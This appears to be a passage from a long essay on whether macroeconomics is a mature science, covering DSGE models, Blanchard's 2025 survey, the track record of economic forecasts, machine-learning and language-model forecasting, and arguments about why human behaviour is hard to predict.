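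DSGE models are easy to extend, which is also a weakness. Bruegel's *The DSGE Model Quarrel (Again)* quotes the blogger Chris Surro, who criticises the models because they can explain almost anything. If modellers can add banks after a banking crisis and supply chains after a pandemic, explaining each event is little evidence that the models are right. Popper made much the same criticism of Adler. The better models avoid it to the extent that they also have implications for data the modeller didn't use, as HANK models do for tax rebates.

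Economists can compare regions of a country that received different amounts of government money, or study what markets do in the minutes after a central bank surprises them, so the claim that they can experiment only in DSGE models is too strong. They still need some model to get from these results to the effect of a policy on the whole economy, but they can use the results to identify models that do this badly. Such studies also need fewer assumptions that are known to be false.

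### Blanchard's survey

Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, thinks macroeconomists should stop apologising. For the 2025 paper in which he suggests that macroeconomics may be a mature science, he wrote to 50 prominent researchers and got 27 replies:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Have macroeconomists largely converged on methods and main mechanisms? | 17 | 6 |
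| Are slow-moving prices and wages essential for explaining booms and recessions? | 24 | 3 |
| Is the field converging in the right direction? | 17 | 6 |

Blanchard admits that he asked only mainstream researchers, though he defines the mainstream broadly. The survey therefore can't show whether outsiders would agree. Many who voted yes also had reservations. Several accepted sticky prices only because they had no better way to explain why demand matters. One wrote that economists seemed "more divided than ever" about what causes recessions, though they agree on how to model them.

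One dissenter compared macroeconomics to physics in the late nineteenth century, just before relativity and quantum theory, and called HANK models "epicycles", after the extra circles in Ptolemy's astronomy. Another said that the foundations of the spending equation have no empirical support, and that the evidence on how firms set prices contradicts the sticky-price models. A third thought that people too often confuse learning about a DSGE model with learning about the world, and that older kinds of model are more useful to policymakers. None of the 27 proposed a fundamentally different approach.

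To decide whether the field is mature, Blanchard asked Claude, an AI model, what defines a mature science, and marked macroeconomics against its list of eight features. He answered yes to seven of them:

- widely accepted core theories
- agreement on methods
- knowledge that accumulates
- specialised subfields that stay connected
- professional institutions
- practical uses
- ways of correcting errors

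For predictive power he wrote "limited", and gave a total of 7.5 out of 8.

The score weights all eight features equally, so journals and university departments count for as much as successful prediction, though a field could have many journals and departments and still be entirely mistaken. If predictive power counted for half the total, the same marks would give 6 out of 8. Some of the seven marks are also generous. Blanchard gives full marks for practical uses mainly because central banks have their own DSGE models and changed how they set policy partly in response to research. This shows that the research has been influential, but not that it made policy better. Inflation targeting, for example, began in New Zealand in 1990, before New Keynesian DSGE models existed.

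In *Is Macroeconomics a Mature Science* (Conversable Economist, 2025), Timothy Taylor doesn't regard macroeconomists' limited ability to predict as a fatal flaw, since every discovery in any science shows that some earlier prediction was wrong. But a discovery in physics usually makes physicists' predictions more accurate, and Taylor doesn't say that discoveries in macroeconomics do the same.

### What agreement is worth

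Kuhn thought scientists need a shared framework before they can solve puzzles together, so convergence may well help macroeconomists make progress. Whether convergence is also a sign that they have already made progress depends on why they converged.

Some macroeconomists changed their minds because of evidence. Lucas and Prescott's followers began with models in which prices adjust freely and monetary policy does little, but most of the field now accepts that prices adjust slowly and monetary policy matters. Blanchard (2008), in *The State of Macro*, explains the change by noting that "facts do not go away". Agreement is better evidence when it comes from people who gave up a view they wanted to keep than from people who agreed all along. By the same reasoning, the Keynesians' acceptance that households plan ahead is some evidence for Lucas's view.

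Economists also agree for reasons that have less to do with truth. Blanchard complains that journal editors sometimes insist on a model of the whole economy, even in a paper about one small part of it. A young economist who wants to publish will then build a DSGE model whatever the evidence for it. One of his respondents called much of the convergence a "stale echo chamber". Blanchard himself warned of herding in the 2008 paper, where he declared the state of macroeconomics good. It came out in August, a month before Lehman Brothers failed. In 2025 he wrote that he would say the same again, because he had meant that economists were building on a common structure, and they still are.

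Agreement on method should at least make mistakes easier to find. Brault could find what was wrong with McDonald and Shalizi's program within weeks because other economists had already written the same model in standard code. Kirkby (2021) recomputed the results of several well-known papers in quantitative macroeconomics. All the main conclusions survived, but most of the papers contained some numbers that were wrong by enough to matter. Results in psychology have held up less well when experiments were repeated, but recomputing is an easier test because it checks only whether a model implies what its builders said it did.

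Economists' opinions don't easily settle whether knowledge has accumulated. Sargent (2025), in *Macroeconomics after Lucas*, says that Lucas made it a rule to preserve the numerical successes of earlier researchers, including the Keynesians he wanted to replace. Blanchard thinks the revolution Lucas led also destroyed some knowledge. He still recommends the simple pre-Lucas model in undergraduate textbooks, which has no planning households, for thinking quickly about a new situation. When he asks whether the three-equation model describes the economy better, his first answer is "a clear no".

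## Whether economic forecasts have become more accurate

Central banks use DSGE models to forecast as well as to explain, and anyone can measure a forecast's accuracy once the official figures come out. Economists published forecasts for decades before DSGE models existed, so the records are long enough to show whether the field as a whole has improved.

### Growth and inflation since the war

Heilemann and Stekler (2012), in *Has the Accuracy of Macroeconomic Forecasts for Germany Improved?*, scored forecasts for each year from 1967 to 2010. The forecasts came from a group of German research institutes, the country's council of economic experts, the federal government and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. All four published between October and January. On average they missed growth by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the forecaster, and inflation by 0.6 or 0.7.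 Averaged over the four, the record by decade looks like this:

| Years | Average error on growth | Growth RMSE ÷ standard deviation | Average error on inflation | Inflation RMSE ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–79 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| 1980–89 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 1990–99 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 2000–10 | 1.4 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.98 |

A ratio of 1 means that the forecasters did no better than someone who guessed the decade's average every year.

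Errors in growth forecasts fell by a third in the 1980s, stayed low in the 1990s and then rose most of the way back to their earlier level. The ratio hardly changed in the 1980s, which suggests that errors fell because the economy became calmer rather than because forecasters improved. The figures for the last decade depend heavily on 2009, when German output fell by 5%. The institutes and the council published their forecasts in October and November 2008 and missed the slump. The OECD and the government published a little later and expected falls of 1% and 2.5%, and their ratios for the decade were only 0.7 and 0.6.

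The average error in inflation forecasts halved after the 1970s and stayed low. It was half a point in both the 1990s and the following decade, but the ratios imply that the skill score fell from 0.84 to only about 0.05. During the 1990s German inflation fell from 4.5% to about 1%, and the forecasts fell with it. In the following decade inflation barely moved, so forecasters could be accurate without much skill.

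The OECD's forecasts for other countries have not all improved. Its average error on American growth was 1.0 percentage point in both the 1970s and 2000–10. Its average error on British growth fell from 1.4 points to 0.8 between those periods.

According to Heilemann and Stekler, Victor Zarnowitz, who spent decades collecting American forecasts, found no improvement in forecasts of real output between 1953 and 1989. Some of his other results seem more encouraging. *An Analysis of Annual and Multiperiod Quarterly Aggregate Forecasts* (Zarnowitz 1992) examines forecasts of gross national product (GNP) in current dollars, which rises with prices as well as with output. The earliest forecasts were very inaccurate. For 1947, a small and reputable group predicted that GNP would fall by 6%, but it rose by about 11%. Forecasters later improved steadily relative to a simple rule that assumed growth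 would equal the average of the previous four years. Their average error fell from 84% of the rule's in 1956–63 to 44% in 1969–76.

Both findings can be true, because errors on output and prices may cancel out. In the 1970s the German institutes overestimated growth by 0.7 points a year and underestimated inflation by the same amount, so their forecasts of total spending would have been about right on average. American forecasters who made the same two errors would have appeared accurate on GNP in current dollars.

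Zarnowitz (1991) argued in *Has Macro-Forecasting Failed?* that forecasters had done considerably better than in the early post-war years, relative to what could reasonably be expected of them. But the gains had not been enough to cope with the serious recessions and inflation that came later. In *The Record and Improvability of Economic Forecasting*, he was more cautious and found no definite trend in accuracy.

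To estimate how far forecast errors could fall, Heilemann and Stekler gave a model of the German economy the true values of everything it normally has to assume, such as world trade, interest rates and the price of oil. Its growth forecasts for the 1980s were still off by 0.6 percentage points, compared with about 1.0 for the real forecasters. Its inflation forecasts were off by 0.4 points, hardly better than theirs. These figures are only a rough guide to the lowest achievable error, because a better model might be more accurate. The official growth figures used to judge forecasts are also revised. Between 1968 and 1999, the first figure differed from the final one by 0.4 points on average.

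### Smaller errors in a calmer economy

From the mid-1980s until 2007, a period economists call the Great Moderation, growth and inflation in the United States varied much less than before. Forecast errors shrank too, but they would have shrunk even without better forecasting, because steadier growth and inflation are easier to predict.

Before each meeting of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, the staff prepare a forecast long known as the Greenbook. Christina Romer and David Romer reported in 2000 that it predicted inflation very well up to two years ahead. Edge and Gürkaynak (2010), in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, found that Greenbooks from 1992 to 2004 had almost no ability to predict inflation beyond the current quarter. The difference probably reflects a change in how inflation behaved rather than a decline in the staff's skill. Inflation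 swung widely in the Romers' period but fluctuated around a steady level in the later one.

In 2009, Peter Tulip found something similar for growth. Growth became much steadier after the mid-1980s. The staff's forecast errors also shrank, but by less, so their skill dropped. Much of the variation that disappeared was the kind they could have predicted.

Other forecasters have similar records. In 2006 Antonello D'Agostino, Domenico Giannone and Paolo Surico compared forecasts from the Greenbook, from a survey of private forecasters and from several statistical models. The errors had fallen notably for all of them, but the forecasts had largely lost their advantage over assuming that nothing would change. In 2021 Oya Celasun and colleagues evaluated the growth forecasts that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) made for 2004 to 2017. The IMF's short-term forecasts were about as accurate as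 private ones. Its forecasts for several years ahead tended to be too optimistic, and in up to half of countries they were less accurate than assuming that growth would match its recent average.

The calm also partly excuses economists, since a low skill score in such a period doesn't show that they have become worse at forecasting.

### Recessions

Forecasters do worst on recessions, which are also what most people want them to predict. The German institutes and the council foresaw none of the five recessions between 1967 and 2010. For 1975, all four German forecasters expected growth of 2% or 2.5%, but output fell by 3.5%. In Zarnowitz's data, eight of the ten forecasts for 1954, 1958, 1970 and 1974 predicted growth, but American output fell in all four years.

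Forecasts have been no better elsewhere. Prakash Loungani of the IMF reported in 2001 that private forecasters had predicted only two of the 60 recessions of the 1990s a year ahead. In 2018 Loungani, Zidong An and João Tovar Jalles published a larger study of 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They found that forecasters usually sensed that a recession year would differ from other years, but badly underestimated how far output would fall until the year was almost over. Official forecasters did no better than private ones.

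Part of this failure comes from asking forecasters for a single number. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that there is a 15% chance of a recession in which output shrinks by 2%, and an 85% chance of 3% growth. The weighted average makes 2.25% growth the best single forecast, and forecasts made this way will miss every recession. Asking for probabilities is a fairer test, though forecasters can still be too certain. In October 2022 a model run by Bloomberg's economists put the chance of an American recession within a year at 100%, but the economy kept growing.

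A well-known warning sign of recession failed at about the same time. American recessions have usually followed when long-term interest rates fell below short-term ones. In 2009 Glenn Rudebusch and John Williams showed that a simple rule based on this gap had beaten professional forecasters at predicting recessions a few quarters ahead. Long-term rates fell below short-term ones in 2022, but no recession came in 2023 or 2024. The rule's earlier success may have been partly luck, since there have been only about a dozen post-war recessions to test it on, or this may have been an occasional miss by a good rule.

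### DSGE models against their rivals

Noah Smith complains that DSGE models often forecast worse than a simple rule. Edge and Gürkaynak tested this on the Smets–Wouters model. They estimated it more than 300 times, each time using only the figures available on a given forecast date. They compared its forecasts with those in the Greenbook and those from a *Bayesian vector autoregression*, a statistical model that predicts each series from the recent values of all the series.

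The DSGE model's errors in this comparison were no larger than those of the other forecasts, except on inflation in the very near future, which the Fed's staff predicted better. The model was also usually more accurate than simply assuming that each quarter would be like the last. Central bankers had taken earlier results of this kind as a triumph for the model.

To assess how good the best forecaster was, the two economists fitted a line to the forecasts and outcomes and measured the share of the variation in outcomes that it explained. This test is lenient because fitting the line after the fact corrects any consistent bias in the forecasts.

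| Share of variation explained, 1992–2006 | Growth, current quarter | Growth, three quarters later | Inflation, current quarter | Inflation, three quarters later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSGE model | 8% | 8% | 13% | 2% |
| Statistical model | 0% | 1% | 17% | 4% |
| Federal Reserve staff | 13% | 0% | 48% | 2% |

The DSGE model forecast more accurately than its competitors, but none of them was very accurate. Its inflation forecasts for six quarters ahead had a root mean squared error of about 0.9 percentage points at an annual rate. So if it predicted 2% inflation, a central banker could be 95% confident only that inflation would be between about 0.2% and 3.8%.

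Christopher Sims, who shared the Nobel prize in economics the following year, objected to calling such forecasts poor. The only forecast that often matched or beat the DSGE model was the average of the whole period, which nobody could have known at the time. Sims also thought it useful for policymakers to know how uncertain they should be, and Sweden's central bank was publishing ranges at least as wide. He is right that the results don't prove the forecasters incompetent, since nobody has shown that they could have done better. But a bank that relied on these forecasts knew very little about next year's growth.

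Some of the DSGE model's trouble forecasting growth came from bad data. Official population figures jump whenever a census finds people whom earlier counts had missed, and the model's output forecasts depend on population. When Edge, Gürkaynak and Kısacıkoğlu smoothed out the jumps in *Judging the DSGE Model by Its Forecast* (2016, preliminary draft), the growth forecasts improved a great deal, but the inflation forecasts hardly changed.

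The statistical model was also a rather weak benchmark, because it has to estimate so many numbers that its estimates easily reflect noise rather than a real pattern. Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi (2013), in *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?*, tested simpler ones. One had only three series (growth, inflation and the interest rate), and another predicted each series from its own past. Both were mostly more accurate than the larger statistical model. How they compared with the DSGE model depended on the variable and on how far ahead the forecast was. For growth, the model using only the series' own past did best one quarter ahead, and the DSGE model did best two years ahead. For inflation, the reverse was true. So Smith's complaint is true of some forecasts but not of DSGE models in general.

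DSGE models have the same weaknesses around recessions as human forecasters, and some of their own. In 2011 Volker Wieland and Maik Wolters compared six models, several of them DSGE, with professional forecasts during the last five American recessions. The models' average forecast was nearly as accurate as the professionals' and did relatively well during recoveries, as one would expect of models that assume the economy will return to normal.

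The Smets–Wouters model's year-ahead forecasts for the 2008 crisis were about as wrong as those of private forecasters. As the bad quarters approached, private forecasters used monthly figures and the news to revise their forecasts. The model did not include banks, used only quarterly data and predicted interest rates far below zero. Donald Kohn, who had recently retired as the Fed's vice chair, said the model was not useful when policymakers needed it most.

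### Whether good policy removes predictability

Edge and Gürkaynak argue that poor forecasts may even be evidence for a DSGE model. If a central bank sees inflation coming, it raises interest rates and prevents it, so the only inflation left is the kind that surprised the bank, which nobody can forecast.

Suppose that visible pressures would typically move inflation 2 points from its target, and that surprises typically move it another 1 point. If the central bank does nothing, the variance of inflation is 4 + 1 = 5. A forecaster who understands everything except the surprises has a mean squared error of 1 and a skill score of 0.80. Now suppose the bank offsets nine-tenths of the visible pressure. The variance drops to 0.04 + 1 = 1.04, and the forecaster's skill score falls to 0.04 even though the forecast errors are the same.

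German inflation forecasts after 1999 fit this pattern, since their errors stayed steady while their skill disappeared. But these results are just as consistent with inflation having become stable by luck. Edge and Gürkaynak acknowledge the general problem. A crude theory in which inflation is a constant plus random noise also implies that nobody can forecast it, so forecasting results from calm periods don't show whether a model is good.

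Ricardo Reis, then at Columbia University, doubted that good policy explained the model's low forecasting power. If it did, the model's errors should not have become large and persistent in 2008–10, unless policy had suddenly stopped working. Reis thought that bigger shocks had exposed the model's faults. David Romer pointed out that in models of this family, inflation depends on the output gap, which is partly predictable from its own past, so inflation should be partly predictable too.

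The model also limits how far this excuse applies. Both wages and prices change slowly in it, so a central bank can't hold inflation and output steady at the same time. According to the 2016 draft, growth and inflation should therefore not both be unpredictable. Growth did become slightly predictable with the corrected population figures, which supports the model a little.

Sims suggested looking at interest rates instead. A central bank offsets visible pressures on inflation by moving its interest rate, so the rate should be easier to predict than inflation. The Smets–Wouters model explained between 11% and 20% of the quarterly changes in the interest rate one to five quarters after the current one, but almost none of the movement in inflation. The statistical model did about as well, so this result supports the argument about policy more than it supports DSGE models.

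Edge and colleagues also tested the model on a period when there was more to predict, from 1970 until the Great Moderation, and its forecasts explained far more of what happened. But they had to use figures that statisticians had revised long afterwards, and a model that economists designed in the 2000s, knowing how the 1970s had turned out.

Reis would rather judge DSGE models on how well they estimate the effects of policy than on their forecasts. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, which no economist could have been expected to foresee, the Fed cut interest rates sharply. Reis used the Smets–Wouters model to estimate what would have happened without the extra cuts. Quarterly inflation in the spring of 2003 would have been about zero instead of 0.3%, and output would have shrunk slightly through much of 2002. Policymakers want estimates like these, but nobody can check them against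 an outcome. Reis grants that poor forecasts are a strong hint that the estimates may be unreliable too, and recommends testing the separate parts of the model against natural experiments.

### Real forecasts and reconstructed ones

Most DSGE forecasts in studies like these are reconstructions. An economist in 2010 works out what a model would have forecast in 1992, using the figures published at the time and estimating the model only on earlier data. But Smets and Wouters chose their model's equations after other researchers had spent some twenty years trying alternatives and keeping what fitted. As Reis observed, the model's structure therefore reflects knowledge of the 1990s and early 2000s, even when the forecast uses only data available at the time.

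Whether a model's builders had already seen the data seems to matter. Gürkaynak and colleagues found that the Smets–Wouters model's inflation forecasts got worse, relative to simpler methods, towards the end of their sample. The model's builders had used data up to about 2004, so only the last few years were a true test. That period is too short to prove much, but one would expect the forecasts to be worse on data the builders had not seen.

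The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has a forecast record without this problem. Its economists have run a DSGE model for most meetings of the interest-rate committee since 2011 and saved the forecasts, which they began publishing in 2014. The model is related to the Smets–Wouters model, with one large addition made in 2010: firms borrow from lenders who charge more when borrowers look risky.

Cai, Del Negro and colleagues (2018), in *DSGE Forecasts of the Lost Recovery*, examined the first five years. The model was about as accurate as two surveys of private forecasters. It was much better on growth than the median projection of the Fed's own policymakers, especially three years ahead. On inflation the policymakers did better up to two years ahead, and the model did better after that. (At the longest horizon there were only six forecasts to compare.)

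Cai and colleagues trace the model's success in forecasting growth to its lending part, which implied a slow recovery from the financial crisis when many forecasters expected a quick one. The modellers had added lending because of the crisis. Lakatos would have counted the addition as progress because it led to a risky prediction that was roughly correct, although by itself it looks like the patching that critics complain about. The prediction was not a complete surprise, since Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff had already argued from centuries of history that recoveries from financial crises are slow.

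*The New York Fed DSGE Model* (Del Negro, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) extended the record to 2023. Before the pandemic, the model forecast growth about as accurately as private forecasters did, and inflation slightly less accurately. The model was at a disadvantage because it was compared with the average of many forecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one of them, and because the inflation forecasters almost always had an extra quarter of data. However, it also had some advantage, because the economists who ran it used financial markets' or bond dealers' expectations of interest rates as inputs.

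From late 2020 to mid-2023, typical errors in both the model's and private forecasters' predictions of growth and inflation were at least twice as large as before the pandemic, except at very short horizons. These figures leave out the two quarters of 2020 when output collapsed and rebounded, which would have dominated the results. The model became less accurate than private forecasters on growth at longer horizons, and its existing disadvantage on inflation became much larger.

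### What the model got wrong after the pandemic

In the spring of 2020 the New York economists decided that the pandemic was not an ordinary recession and gave the model new temporary shocks to demand, productivity and people's willingness to work. They later changed its interest-rate rule, after the Fed announced a new inflation policy. The model's forecasting record therefore partly reflects the economists' judgment, though they made these changes before they knew the outcomes.

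By December 2021 inflation had risen steeply. The model attributed almost all of the rise to *cost-push shocks*, which raise firms' prices without any increase in demand. Such shocks had faded fairly fast in past data, so the model predicted that inflation would soon fall. Private forecasters predicted much the same, and both were badly wrong. The model was more accurate than the private forecasters on growth in 2022. It predicted less growth than they did because the boost from low interest rates was wearing off.

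Del Negro and colleagues offer several explanations for the miss on inflation. Russia's invasion of Ukraine added a shock that nobody could have included in a 2021 forecast. The cost-push shocks may have lasted longer than earlier ones did. The model also represents all households as one, so it may have missed the effect of government payments to people likely to spend them. Models with many different households were designed to capture this effect, but they would not necessarily have forecast the inflation.

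In June 2022, with the Fed raising interest rates quickly, the model predicted that output would shrink slightly in both 2022 and 2023, and the New York economists put the chance of a "soft landing" at about 10%. Instead, output grew by about 1% in 2022 and by more than 3% in 2023. The model's inflation forecast, like those of private forecasters, was again too low.

In the model's later estimates, most of the economy's strength came from favourable financial shocks, since companies could borrow more cheaply than it had forecast. That may be correct, but Romer's complaint about shocks inferred from the outcome applies here too. The forecasts are a better test because they were made before the outcome was known.

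Del Negro and colleagues give their model "a passing grade" and argue that forecasting matters, because if a model forecasts badly, "it is far from obvious why its quantitative results should be trusted". Edge and Gürkaynak are less demanding and hold that forecasting ability is not a proper measure of a model at all. Del Negro and colleagues' view is more convincing for the years after 2020, when growth and inflation moved a great deal and there was clearly something to predict. But the surveys did only somewhat better, so the failure was not limited to DSGE models.

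### Machine learning and language models

Machine learning has improved some economic forecasts. In 2021 Marcelo Medeiros and colleagues used more than a hundred data series to forecast American inflation from 1990 to 2015. The best method, which averages many decision trees, cut the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with simple rules, equivalent to cutting the root mean squared error by about 16%. In 2022 Philippe Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found that such gains, across several economic series, came mostly from letting one variable's effect depend on the level of others. The gains were largest in times of uncertainty and financial stress, when other forecasts fail.

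The gains are still much smaller than those AI has brought to hurricane forecasting, partly because economists have far less data. Quarterly output figures for the United States go back only to 1947, so there are just over 300 of them, and the early ones come from a very different economy.

Researchers have also tried models that learn general patterns from large, varied collections of time series, such as electricity use and web traffic, and apply those patterns to new series. In 2024 Andrea Carriero and colleagues tested several of these models on a standard set of American economic data. The better ones were competitive with established statistical methods but did not clearly beat them.

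The problem of reconstructed forecasts is worse with language models. In 2023 Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici of the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis asked PaLM, a Google language model, to forecast inflation as if from various dates since 2019. Its errors were smaller than those of a leading survey of forecasters in most years. But PaLM had been trained on text written after many of those dates, so its forecasts may have drawn on the inflation figures it was supposed to predict. In 2025 Alejandro Lopez-Lira and colleagues showed that a language model could reproduce exact past values of economic series, and that telling it to ignore everything after a certain date did not stop it from using later information.

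Language models have improved greatly since then, and a current one may well forecast better than economists. A fair test has to use figures published after the model's training ended, and there are only four of those a year for economic growth.

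## Whether human behaviour is harder to predict in principle

The difficulty of predicting people may excuse low accuracy in economics and psychology without excusing slow progress. Defenders of these fields often say that nobody could forecast much better than they do, because people are harder to predict than planets. Suppose chance limits the skill score for some forecast to 0.4, where 1 is perfect. That limit excuses forecasters who score 0.4, but not those who have scored 0.1 for thirty years, because they had plenty of room to improve. A reason for thinking people are hard to predict may therefore excuse low accuracy, slow improvement, or both.

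### Complexity

The usual argument that human behaviour is harder to predict is that social life has too many causes. An economy contains millions of households and firms that affect one another, and nobody can run the same recession twice with one thing changed. If economists can't isolate the causes, they can't learn how those causes combine, so they can't predict the result.

But meteorologists can't rerun a storm either, and their forecasts have gained about a day of range per decade. Complexity does limit forecasts because, as Edward Lorenz of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology explained, any small error in measuring today's weather grows. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, estimated that such errors double every two to four days. If this doubling were the only limit, halving the initial error would always add another few days, and better instruments could extend forecasts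 indefinitely.

Lorenz had argued in 1969 that the problem is worse, because errors grow faster at smaller scales, such as those of the clouds in a storm system and the eddies in each cloud. Errors at the smallest scales reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, they cause errors of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind across the larger weather pattern. These larger errors then double every three days, as they would if they had been there from the start.

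Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, gives a simple calculation. Suppose a computer model divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts storms well for seven days. Halving the size of the boxes brings in finer detail, but if errors in that detail grow twice as fast, the gain is only half of seven days. The next halving gains a quarter of seven days, and so on:

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

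Even an infinitely powerful computer could not forecast the weather more than two weeks ahead unless the error in its starting data were exactly zero. Palmer adds that nobody has proved that the equations of fluid motion impose this limit.

The two-week figure is less firm than people tend to assume. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report that extrapolated from an early, crude model. They adjusted the starting conditions given to GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecasts matched what had happened. Over 732 forecasts for 2020, this cut the ten-day error by 86% on average, and in a smaller set some skill lasted 33 days. Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments depend on knowing the outcome. The same adjusted conditions cut a different AI model's errors by at most 21%,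 so much of the gain probably came from compensating for errors in GraphCast itself.

Leaving out detail can even improve a forecast. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained AI models on a simulated system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Models given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them with about a seventh of the error of models given everything. The researchers think that such models learn how small things affect large ones on average, without picking up the fast-growing errors in the small things. They found something similar in Pangu-Weather, a real weather model. The version that moves forward a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version that moves forward an hour at a time.

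A complex system can still be predictable on a large scale. Northcott (2022), in *Reflexivity and fragility*, points out that summers are reliably warmer than winters, though the weather is a standard example of complexity. Lorenz distinguished forecasting the sequence of events from working out how a change such as doubled carbon dioxide would alter the climate. Economists who say they can estimate the effect of a policy but not next year's growth claim the second ability. Their position is coherent, but climate scientists can support theirs with physical laws that other people have tested.

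Those laws are probably meteorologists' main advantage. They don't experiment on the atmosphere, but physicists have experimented on air and water vapour, which obey the same laws in a flask as in a storm. *Empirical Precision and Theoretical Depth Across the Sciences* (2026) argues that a test's precision depends largely on its background assumptions, and compares how far scientists in different fields can check those assumptions separately or design tests that don't rely on the doubtful ones. Psychologists have laboratories too, but a student choosing between small gambles in one may behave quite differently when choosing a mortgage.

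Complexity therefore explains low accuracy but not a lack of improvement, because weather forecasts kept improving even though the weather is complex too. A better explanation for slow improvement is that few laws carry over from the laboratory and there are few recessions to learn from.

### People who hear the forecast

People, unlike planets, can read forecasts about themselves and act on them. If an economist predicts a shortage of plumbers, more people may train as plumbers and prevent the shortage. The Lucas critique is about people adjusting to a new policy, but here they adjust to the prediction itself. This seems to mean that publishing a forecast must make it wrong.

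Two papers from 1954 showed that a public forecast can be correct even if people react to it. Suppose the price of wheat at harvest will be $12 minus half the price that farmers expect, because farmers who expect a high price plant more. They now expect $10, so without a forecast the price would be $7. If an economist publishes a forecast of $7, farmers will expect $7 and plant less, and the price will be $8.50. A published forecast of $8 would be correct, since 12 minus half of 8 is 8.

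Herbert Simon showed that an election forecast can be correct even after everyone has read it. On a graph with the published forecast of a candidate's vote share along the bottom and the actual share up the side, both from 0% to 100%, a diagonal line marks the forecasts that come true. The curve of actual results can't start below the diagonal, because no share is less than 0%, and it can't end above it, because no share is more than 100%. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point will be correct.

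Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) proved a more general version in *The Predictability of Social Events*. They wrote the outcome as *p* = *R*(*P*), where *P* is the public forecast and *R* describes how people react to it. At least one forecast will be correct even after people react to it if *R* is continuous (small changes in the forecast never make the outcome jump) and bounded (the outcome stays within fixed limits).

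If the result doesn't vary continuously with the published forecast, there may be no forecast that would prove correct. Suppose a candidate's supporters stay at home if the forecast is above 50%, leaving the candidate with 45%, and otherwise turn out and deliver 55%. Every possible forecast is then wrong. Real supporters would differ in how confident they had to be before they stayed at home, which would probably smooth out the jump.

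Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that even if a correct forecast exists, the forecaster can find it only by knowing the whole of *R*, including how far people will believe the forecast. If the farmers move their expectation only halfway to the published figure, the correct forecast is $7.60 instead of $8. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

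Palacio-Vera is more optimistic about cases where people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers avoiding a busy road. If these people also learn from their mistakes, they settle into a pattern that a forecaster can predict without knowing how many people believe forecasts. For example, if farmers always expect last year's price, the price might go from $10 to $7, $8.50, $7.75 and $8.13, getting closer to $8 each year. In a bank run, by contrast, people copy what they expect others to do. A forecaster whom everyone believes could be right whether they predict that the bank will fail or that it will survive, so being right would be a poor test of their theory.

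Things that change in response to people's ideas about them can still be predictable. Northcott's example is the domestic dog. People's ideas about dogs have changed dogs greatly over perhaps 15,000 years, yet breeders can predict roughly what a cross will produce.

People's reactions to predictions cannot explain most of the predictive failures cited in this dispute. The families in the Fragile Families study never saw the predictions about their children, yet those predictions were still poor. Optimistic forecasts are also unlikely to have caused the German slump of 1975.

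People's reactions to a prediction matter most where they can make money from it. In 2016 David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff checked 97 patterns that researchers had reported in American share returns. The extra return from these patterns was 26% lower in the years after the original data ended, and 58% lower after the research came out. The first drop happened before most investors could have read the research, so it gives a rough idea of how much of the original return was luck. Much of the further drop probably came from investors trading on the patterns. In such markets, these reactions excuse both low accuracy and slow improvement, because trading on a newly discovered pattern weakens it. They are a weak excuse for psychologists, whose subjects seldom know what psychologists have predicted.

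### New ideas and missing laws

Popper thought he could prove that nobody can predict the future course of history. *Can we predict the future course of history?* lays out his argument in steps, which come down to these:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No scientific method can predict what people will come to know.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
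4. So there can be no science of history comparable to theoretical physics.

His case for the second step is that anyone who could say today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. This argument is convincing about the content of a discovery but less convincing about its effects. Engineers in the 1970s could predict fairly well how many components a computer chip would hold ten years later, without knowing how anyone would fit them on.

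Popper aimed his argument at Marx, but it may not apply even to him. Mises Wire mentions the objection that Marx described tendencies and didn't think them inevitable. Popper himself accepted that economists can test a theory by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. His argument explains why economists can't describe the economy of 2080, but it does little to explain failures to forecast next year's inflation, since few inventions change prices that quickly.

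The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made a broader argument in *After Virtue* (1981). He noticed that social scientists keep using generalisations despite known counter-examples, and can't say exactly where those generalisations apply. One of his examples was a finding that crime in blocks of flats rises with the building's height, up to thirteen floors. Nobody could say whether it would hold in another country or another century. MacIntyre concluded that such generalisations are more like proverbs than laws.

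He gave four reasons why this won't change. The first is Popper's argument that predicting the invention of the wheel would have meant inventing it, an example The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* repeats. Second, people can't predict decisions they have yet to make. Third, they try to outguess one another, as in a game, and often gain by being unpredictable. Fourth, trivial accidents can have large effects, as when William III of England died after his horse stumbled on a molehill.

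According to the study guide *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, MacIntyre thought some things about people are predictable, including what they schedule and statistical regularities in their behaviour. He still seems to have underrated psychology, since Weber's rule about weights and Kahneman and Tversky's findings about risky choices have held up well.

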